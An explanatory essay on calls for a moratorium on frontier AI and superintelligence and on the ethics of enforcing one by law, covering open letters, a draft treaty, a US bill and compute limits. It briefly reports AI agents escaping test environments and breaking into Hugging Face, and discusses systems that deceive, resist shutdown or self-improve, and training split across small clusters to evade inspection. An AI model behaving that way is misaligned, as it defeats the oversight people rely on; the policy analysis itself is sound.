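# Calls for a moratorium on AI development and the ethics of enforcing one by law

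## The calls for a moratorium and what they ask of governments

A moratorium on AI development stops some defined part of that work, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met, while a ban has no planned end. Since March 2023, scientists, company heads, politicians, religious leaders and campaign groups have called for one or the other. Nearly all of these calls concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, or superintelligence, a future AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The fears behind them range from propaganda and mass unemployment to human extinction.

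The first of these appeals went mainly to AI companies. Most later ones go to governments, and some signatories now want criminal penalties. This shift raises a new moral question, because a government that bans an activity has to decide what to do with people who continue it.

### What there is to stop

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is a very large mathematical function that predicts how a passage of text continues. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, computers run the function over an enormous collection of text, compare each predicted token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual next token, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the function predicts well and has abilities that no programmer wrote into it. Developers then train it further on sample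 answers and on tasks such as programming, where success makes the same behaviour more likely in future. They often learn what the finished model can do only by testing it.

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for the first and largest stage of training as six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 190 years to do this, while 10,000 such chips working together with no loss of efficiency would take about a week.

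Calls for a moratorium usually target large training runs. Such a run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity and money, so few organisations can attempt one and outsiders have some chance of noticing. Stopping a run also prevents a dangerous model from being created, whereas anyone who obtains a finished model's parameters can copy them and run the model on far fewer machines than the training took. However, algorithmic progress allows developers to reach the same capability with less compute, so a compute limit that catches every dangerous model this year may miss some a few years later.

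A law might regulate four activities, namely research, training, release and use. Research includes devising methods, running experiments and publishing results, and much of it needs only a few people and modest equipment. Training produces a particular model. Release makes the model available to other people, either through paid access or by publishing its parameters. Use is whatever those people then do with it. Rules on use resemble ordinary criminal law and rules on release resemble the licensing of medicines, and neither kind is very controversial in principle. Rules on training and research apply earlier, before anyone outside the laboratory has encountered the product.

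Training and research overlap. A large training run is a manufacturing process, but it is also the experiment by which researchers learn what a bigger model or a new method can do. A law that forbids the run also forbids that experiment, even if it permits all theoretical work and small-scale tests.

### The two proposals of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, published an open letter dated 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make new systems "safe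 beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing models could continue, and the signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general.

The signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. They did not say what should happen to a laboratory that defied the moratorium. They also gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", which any statute would need. In a footnote, they listed precedents on which society had already "hit pause": human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous) and eugenics.

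The first 1,125 signers included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Business Insider reported at the time. There are now 31,810 signers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for some twenty years that advanced AI could kill everyone, declined to sign the letter. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that it asked for too little. He thought making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, so a six-month pause would be far too short. He proposed an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and set a ceiling on training compute. To address the weakness described above, they would lower the ceiling as algorithms improved. He explicitly accepted the use of force to enforce the ban, including an airstrike on a rogue data centre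 as a last resort. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

The letter made headlines but, according to The Decoder, had no effect on the industry's pace. Laboratories went on to train models well beyond GPT-4. Musk, who signed the letter, runs one of the competitors, xAI. No government imposed the moratorium that the letter requested if laboratories did not pause.

The 2023 letter's request for a voluntary pause failed partly because a pause that had to include all key actors gave each of them a reason to wait for the rest. Yudkowsky had already described researchers who expected a catastrophe but kept working because they believed others would continue without them. The same problem remained nearly three years later. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he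 would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Campaigners conclude that only law can bind everyone at once. That seems a fair reading of why the voluntary request failed. But governments ignored the letter too, so the episode gives no evidence that a legal moratorium would have been any easier to get, or that it would have worked.

### From a pause to a prohibition

By 2025 the organisers had changed what they wanted restricted and for how long. In September that year, as the United Nations General Assembly opened its 80th session, more than 300 prominent figures, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or become, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Development could continue under such red lines as long as it did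 not cross them.

The Future of Life Institute went further on 22 October 2025, with a thirty-word statement. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists widely agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public strongly supports it. A preamble, which CBS News quoted, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and notes that leading companies have stated a goal of building it in the coming decade.

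Wozniak signed again, as part of an unusually mixed group that included Richard Branson, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among more than 50,000 early signatories, and judged the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatories.

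The signatories do not all agree on what they signed. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, said that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He argues that medicines and aircraft face a similar rule, under which the maker must prove safety first. A fellow signatory, writing in Asia Times, presented it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. By the definitions above, it is a moratorium because it ends when its conditions are met. The difference is small for a developer who wants to start now, because on either reading the work would be illegal until someone declared the conditions met.

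The statement doesn't name a body to certify the scientific consensus or a way to measure public support. It also doesn't say whom it is addressed to, although only governments can prohibit anything. Under the second condition, public support, the prohibition could stay in place even if every expert agreed that a particular design was safe. It would then rest on a claim about democratic authority over a technology that changes everyone's life, rather than on preventing harm. An argument that supports one condition may therefore not support the other.

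In February 2026, during an international AI summit in New Delhi, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who had served as a minister under three British prime ministers, asked the British government to lead negotiations for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified, and to Britain's early regulation of in vitro fertilisation. He wanted "targeted regulation" of the most powerful models and wanted beneficial applications left free.

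A month later a coalition of faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations met in New Orleans to ratify a longer document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Hardin (2026) announced its publication for the Future of Life Institute on 4 March. It has been endorsed by 313 organisations and signed by 908 individuals, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work. The declaration repeats the two conditions of October with one change of wording. The scientific consensus must now be that superintelligence "can be done" safely, where the earlier text had "will be done". The change may well be accidental, but read strictly it makes the condition easier to meet, because a careful developer might be able to build superintelligence safely even if the actual developers would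 not.

The coalition added demands that do not depend on superintelligence. Under these demands, developers must not design systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable need independent review before development starts. Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. In the case of catastrophe, the declaration threatens prison only after the harm has happened and sets no penalty for the prohibited development itself.

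Alongside the text, the coalition published a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, in which 69% favoured prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. The pollsters were working for campaigners, and voters who favour a prohibition in general may favour it less when it means jailing a researcher. Still, the result somewhat supports the campaigners' claim that the public is not eager for the technology.

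### The calls of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for a bleak forecast it had published the year before, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group's researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it enough for the world to prepare (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The same month, Nobel laureates and other experts met near Rome and declared that nobody should let AI systems improve themselves fully automatically without the means to monitor and halt them. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) covers both that declaration and "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal from inside the industry whose signatories asked the US government to help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

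Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, had become the main concern, which again changes what a moratorium would target. An inspector can in principle find a training run above a certain size. Research that software carries out inside a company is harder to see, and banning it comes much closer to banning a way of doing science.

Campaigners gained new material that summer, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during an OpenAI test. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) recounts that by September a UN-backed scientific panel was warning that safeguards were "unravelling". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). An expert in CNA's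 *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought such an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

British politicians disagreed over whether to ban superintelligence. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Parliament that would prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. The government refused to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Its minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, instead urged countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*).

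Most governments that took a position asked for controls on AI short of a moratorium. On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries (the Future of Life Institute counts 22), together with the European Commission, asked for mandatory testing before a model's release, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists no halt among their requests. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The companies that build the most capable models are mostly American or Chinese, so the governments best placed to enforce a moratorium were among those that did not sign. President Trump told the General Assembly the same week that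 he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Campaigners found the ministers' requests too weak. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which published the British lawmakers' letter, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that states should prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot. Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, demanded that every country license AI systems before both development and release, halt work on recursive self-improvement, shut non-compliant companies out of its market, and make executives criminally liable for significant harm.

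The broadest demand came on 29 September from more than 60 civil society organisations and experts (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text. Many of the groups work on digital rights, labour or racial justice, and they cite present harms such as fraud and surveillance as well as the risk of extinction. The signatories ask governments to impose an immediate global moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier AI, which they define by its potential for severe or widespread harm rather than its rank among current systems. The moratorium could therefore cover a model that had long since fallen behind the most advanced ones.

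Their moratorium would last until five conditions hold: independent certification, disclosure of safety spending and incidents, human rights and environmental duties backed by civil and criminal liability for companies and executives, a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and strict controls in critical sectors such as health and finance. Most of these are laws that a parliament could pass, so governments could end this moratorium themselves, which they could not do if it depended on a scientific consensus. But the fourth condition is itself a ban with no stated end, so the general halt would lift only once a narrower ban had replaced it.

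| Call | Activity to stop | Duration | Addressee | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training above GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, then governments | Legal moratorium as fallback; no penalties named |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinite | Governments | Yes, including military force |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientific consensus and public support | None named | Prohibition; no means named |
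| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Developing superintelligence; certain designs | Same two conditions; none for the designs | None named | Criminal penalties after catastrophic harm |
| British MPs and peers, September 2026 | Developing, deploying and operating superintelligence | Ban | UK government | Statute |
| 21 governments, September 2026 | Release without testing | Until tested | Companies and UN members | Mandatory tests; possible verification body |
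| Aguirre, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement; unlicensed development | No end stated | Every country | Licences, market exclusion, criminal liability for harm |
| Civil society groups, September 2026 | Developing, financing, deploying and selling frontier AI | Until five conditions hold | Governments, companies, investors | Legal moratorium; civil and criminal liability |

### From asking to compelling

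A company's voluntary pause coerces nobody, but the company can end it whenever it wishes, and competitors may use the time to catch up. In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time, Fortune reported.

Governments already use the law to restrict the release of AI models. Fortune (2026) described how Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Few people would call that an attack on free inquiry, since it kept finished products from their users, much as export law has long done with other sensitive goods. An order not to train the models would have been a larger step, and an order not to research how to build them would have been larger still.

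Laws can also impose prison sentences at very different points. A legislature can punish an executive whose system has killed people. It can punish a developer who skips a compulsory safety test, even if nothing goes wrong. Or it can punish someone for training a model, or studying how to, when the model has hurt no one and perhaps never would. Most of the criminal penalties campaigners have proposed in public statements are of the first kind. A ban on development needs something closer to the last, because if the campaigners are right about superintelligence, no courts may be left to try anyone after the harm. Sobel's bill and a proposed American law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would both write the ban into law.

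Enforcing a moratorium by law is morally difficult because it could mean punishing researchers before their work has harmed anyone. States already jail people before harm occurs in other fields, for offences such as conspiracy or possessing explosives without a licence. But those offenders usually intend harm or have something everyone knows is dangerous, while AI researchers normally intend a benefit and experts dispute how dangerous their work is. The feared harm would also come later, perhaps from a system that other people build using the results.

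A law enforcing a moratorium raises the questions of whether a state may punish people for doing research because of what the research may lead to, and whether others may ask it to. People in a democracy are plainly entitled to petition for such a law, but it is less clear whether they should. They would be asking officials to imprison people over a risk that many of those people sincerely deny, and some of the petitioners run companies that compete with the ones the law would stop.

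## What enforcement against AI research would involve

Few campaigners for a legal halt have written down how a state would carry one out. The two most detailed plans are a draft treaty and a US bill. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the treaty in November 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in Congress in September 2026. The treaty would bind states, which would then have to control their own researchers, while the bill would apply directly to people and companies.

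### Limits on chips and training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report its plans beforehand and give the coalition's technical staff access to all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing, and could approve only training methods on an official list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the staff could order a pause. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Developers could also give an existing model up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

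These ceilings are low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so their developers could not legally train them again. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 20 billion parameters reaches the ceiling after about 8 trillion tokens of text. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. People could go on using existing models, and the coalition could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the ceiling.

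The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site, because inspectors cannot count operations on machines they do not know about. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many, but a university laboratory or a small company might. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity consumption, compulsory reports, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

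The limit of 16 chips is low enough that no one could hide a forbidden run on a cluster of that size and finish it in a useful time. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations, and about four years at a more realistic 50% efficiency. But the same chips could reach 10²² in a week or two. A developer could therefore fairly easily carry out a run that should have been reported, and inspectors would depend on somebody telling them about it.

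Under the draft, the parties "shall" also assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation was aiming to build superintelligence. This is convenient between states, since no government can prove what another intends. But a state that copied the presumption into its criminal law could convict a researcher of intending to build superintelligence when she had no such aim.

### Why the drafters would restrict research as well

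All of this concerns hardware, but algorithmic progress is the other half of what makes models better. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. If a capability needs 10²⁴ operations today, then after *t* years it needs 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ. It drops below the monitored range, which starts at 10²² operations, when 3ᵗ exceeds 100. This takes ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. After that, anyone could train a model with that capability without telling the inspectors.

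| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that the limits be lowered as methods improve. But the number of chips a person may own without inspection would have to fall at the same rate. If it started at sixteen H100s, it would fall to one after two and a half years and to the equivalent of an ordinary home computer some years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. On their account, a government that wants a long halt has to choose between restricting research into better methods and eventually monitoring everybody's computers. They recommend restricting research, although they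 call doing so "normally a bad idea".

They have two further reasons. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention with as large an effect would cut the 4.2 years to about 2.4, perhaps with little warning. Researchers might also find a way to build AI with far less compute than present methods need, in which case limits on chips would hardly matter.

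The argument's arithmetic is sound, but how much it matters depends on what one fears. A model at the level of today's 10²⁴ runs is not a superintelligence, and many such models are already publicly available. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would take about 8.4 years to fall below the monitored range. Limits on chips might well be enough for a pause of two or three years, but if the trend continued, they clearly would not be enough for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. However, the trend comes from years when laboratories could test new ideas on ever larger clusters, and a ban on large runs would probably slow it.

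AI itself could instead shorten the 4.2 years. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR measured what models can do rather than how much compute they need. But if compute savings sped up to match, to ninefold a year, the period would fall to 2.1 years.

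### Articles VIII and IX

Article VIII of the draft treaty would extend controls from hardware to research. It would restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. An obvious example of the second kind is a method for training one model across many small, scattered clusters, each below the chip limit. The restriction would also cover teaching, publishing and funding such research, so it could affect lecturers, journal editors and charitable foundations as well as researchers.

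The drafters want the restriction to be as narrow as possible and expect almost no damage to other fields, though they accept that it must be "somewhat broad within AI". Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models covers a model's architecture, the rules by which training adjusts its parameters, the way software splits text into tokens, the selection and generation of data, and the training algorithms, but not prompting, which does not change the model. Much of what academic machine-learning researchers publish improves something on that list, and many of those improvements help a hospital's image classifier as much as they help a frontier model. A course on well-known methods would presumably stay lawful, but a seminar on an unpublished improvement might not.

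The head of the treaty's technical body could also change the limits of restricted research immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. This power makes sense if a dangerous discovery could come without warning, but it also means that a researcher's lawful project could become an offence the day after it began.

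Article IX would require each state to punish violations under its own law. It also provides for interviewing researchers, monitoring where they are employed, and placing auditors inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practicable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. They would add whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering, and would have inspectors at permitted training runs look for unfamiliar methods as a sign of forbidden research.

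The drafters say they aim for "non-invasive measures", which is hard to reconcile with the measures they list. An interview may be a small imposition, but a government that tracks where a person works because of what she knows is treating her much like someone who holds military secrets, except that she may never have agreed to it. These measures would fall mostly on people who have broken no rule. The drafters recognise that such powers could serve an authoritarian government, but argue that uncontrolled AI development is more likely to lead to one.

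The plan also assumes that research needs scarce human experts. That assumption was reasonable in 2025 but is weaker now that AI agents do a growing share of the work. Scher and colleagues anticipated that once a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures than any in the draft.

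### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 with a short summary. Axios reported that day, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, that the full text was not yet out. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September and published the text.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence in the United States. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the treaty's ceiling. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who opposed the law could therefore prolong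 the pause by leaving posts in the department empty.

After the pause, a company could develop or sell such systems only with a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before starting development and get approval before releasing the system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

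*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate or circumvent the pause and the prohibitions. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, compares the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair on the length of the sentence, but unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, a person training a model may not know what she has made until afterwards.

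Some of the people the law would restrain support it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among the employees who endorsed the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the September proposal went too far by making the ban both permanent and unilateral. He accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, even one lasting years, and had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023.

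Congress is unlikely to pass the bill. Republicans control both chambers, and Cappelletti thinks its chances are poor. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. In November, Casar turned to a narrower goal, saying that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, so its wording may matter even if it doesn't pass.

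### When an experiment becomes a crime

The sponsors define superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition would qualify. In the summary of 3 September, the first definition covered a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covered a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

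The first definition covers systems that only match human performance, which is well below what most people mean by superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI at about the human level. If he was right, the proposal would have banned a model that was already on sale.

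The sponsors seem to have tightened the wording before they introduced the bill. Stan describes the first definition in the published text as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This no longer covers systems that only match human performance, but it would still cover one that is slightly better than a person at just over half of all tasks. Such a system would be much closer to human level than to superintelligence as the October 2025 statement describes it. How much the definition covers also depends heavily on whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field.

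A separate clause prohibits any system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. The six listed traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Del Schlangen, who criticized the bill in Reason, points out that its sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already run.

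A doctoral student who wants to train an openly available model to write better machine-learning code can calculate beforehand that her compute will be far below 10²⁵. But she can find out whether the model will "greatly accelerate" AI research only by testing it after it is trained. If it does well, she may already possess a prohibited system. A safety researcher who keeps a deceptive model to study deception would possess one from the start, unless an exemption covered her.

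The student could not defend herself simply by saying she meant no harm, because the criminal penalties, as Schlangen notes, extend to reckless violations. Recklessness in criminal law generally means going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. A researcher trying to make AI better at research knows that she might succeed. Experts disagree about whether the risk is unjustified, and a jury would have to decide that after the fact.

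Vagueness is a serious defect in a criminal statute. People need to be able to tell in advance what the law forbids, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for them to do so. An unclear offence with a long sentence would probably lead cautious people to abandon lawful work along with the unlawful, while the reckless people the law is meant to stop carry on.

Advance approval would remove part of the problem, because a company could submit its plan to the department and get an answer before training anything. But students usually don't have lawyers to handle this, as large companies do, and there might be no functioning department during the initial pause.

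Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, considered the same choice and made the opposite decision. They would prefer to regulate models by their capabilities, but they concluded that nobody can confidently predict those before training. They settled for limiting compute, which a researcher can calculate in advance but which is only a rough measure of danger, and a less accurate one each year. A limit on compute seems a much better basis for a prison sentence, because a person can know whether she is breaking it, though it is a worse basis for preventing superintelligence. Article VIII loses some of that clarity, because no one can calculate whether an idea advances the field toward superintelligence.

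### A halt by court order

Some campaigners are seeking a halt under existing law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

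California's unfair competition law lets a judge order a business to stop a practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The order itself would carry no prison term, but a court can fine anyone who defies it and, in stubborn cases, jail them. The plaintiffs' evidence is clever, because a company can hardly call its own chief executive's warnings absurd. But legislators wrote the law mainly to stop dishonest and abusive commerce, and a judge would have to interpret it very broadly to halt an industry's main line of research. An order would normally bind only the companies in the case and those acting with them, so a rival outside the suit could continue. It would also leave one court to decide a question that Congress has so far declined to answer.

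### From funding conditions to prison

These proposals differ most in what happens to a person who refuses to comply. A law can avoid coercion altogether. Common Dreams reported that on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents. The mildest coercive measure is a condition on public money, under which a scientist who rejects the rules loses her grant but may look for another sponsor. A state can also restrict what researchers need. In March 2026, Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a Senate bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Measures against the organisation are more coercive, and measures against the individual are still more so.

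| Measure | Example | What follows for someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | Public grants only for research that follows safety rules | Loss of the grant; privately funded work stays lawful |
| Limits on equipment | Halt to data centre construction; the treaty's limit of 16 chips | No new site; chips must move to a monitored one |
| Permission in advance | Charters under the American bill; inspectors' approval under the treaty | The project cannot lawfully begin |
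| Court order | The suit by Public Citizen and others | Fines, and jail for continued defiance |
| Closure | Dissolution under the American bill | The company ceases to exist |
| Watching individuals | Interviews and tracking of employment under Article IX | Loss of privacy, even for people who comply; penalties under national law |
| Prison | Up to 20 years under the American bill | Loss of liberty |

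These steps are less separate than they look in a table, because all but the first ultimately rely on the threat of prison. If a state orders a data centre to close and the owner keeps it running, the state eventually has to send police. It still matters how far a person must go before she faces prison. Under a licensing law, she may be refused a licence, warned and fined before anyone considers arresting her, and she can stop at any of those stages. If the law is instead a criminal ban with an unclear boundary, the first official to contact her may be a prosecutor.

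Conditions on public grants would barely affect frontier AI companies, which are privately funded. Limits on equipment and requirements to get permission in advance would affect them, because they need large clusters. Neither measure would do much to stop someone who has thought of a more efficient way to train a model and can test it on a few chips. A state could not stop that person by revoking a charter or closing a data centre, so it would have to watch them, forbid them to publish, or threaten them with prison.

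## The case for enforcement

Campaigners for an enforced moratorium rarely set out their whole argument in order. Its strongest version has five premises:

1. A state may use force to stop someone from exposing other people to a serious risk of death without their consent, even if that person has not hurt anyone yet.
2. Developers who try to build superintelligence expose everyone alive to such a risk.
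3. They will not stop unless somebody makes them.
4. A law with penalties would make them stop.
5. The law would do less harm than the danger it removes, and no milder measure would work.

If all five premises are true, states may enforce a moratorium. Premise 2 depends on evidence that experts dispute, and someone who rejects it can accept the other four and still oppose the law.

### Exposing other people to risk

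John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. He thought the law could act before any harm had happened, where there was "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public. His principle therefore might not protect people trying to build a superintelligence, even though nobody has yet died because of one.

Enforcement can be justified against a risk even if it never results in harm. Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* describes a man who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping victim and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the victim never finds out. The man has done no harm, but a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him afterwards.

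Suppose he doesn't care about the thrill but does it because someone has promised to make him a slice of toast. Smith thinks this is hardly any better. AI researchers normally intend a benefit, such as curing diseases, which is a far better reason than wanting toast. Their good intentions count for something, but they don't remove the risk and have to be weighed against it.

A right against every increase in risk would absurdly forbid driving, since anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains. Requiring everyone's consent would hardly help, because each resident could then veto every driver. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) considered setting a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights, or allowing some violations but requiring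 compensation. He concluded that the problem seems fatal to such a right unless someone can justify a particular threshold. Compensation would not help in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it.

Thresholds also lead to strange results. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000, and the man picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. His victim's risk is one in 600,000, but surely a bystander may still stop him. Or suppose a factory owner dumps poison in a river, giving each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Nobody's individual risk reaches the threshold, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmed is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

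The river problem doesn't arise for human extinction. Everyone would die together, so each person's risk equals the chance of extinction. If that chance were one in a thousand, a developer would be exposing every person on Earth to 500 times the limit in the example. A threshold therefore supports the campaigners' case if they can show that the chance is anywhere near that large.

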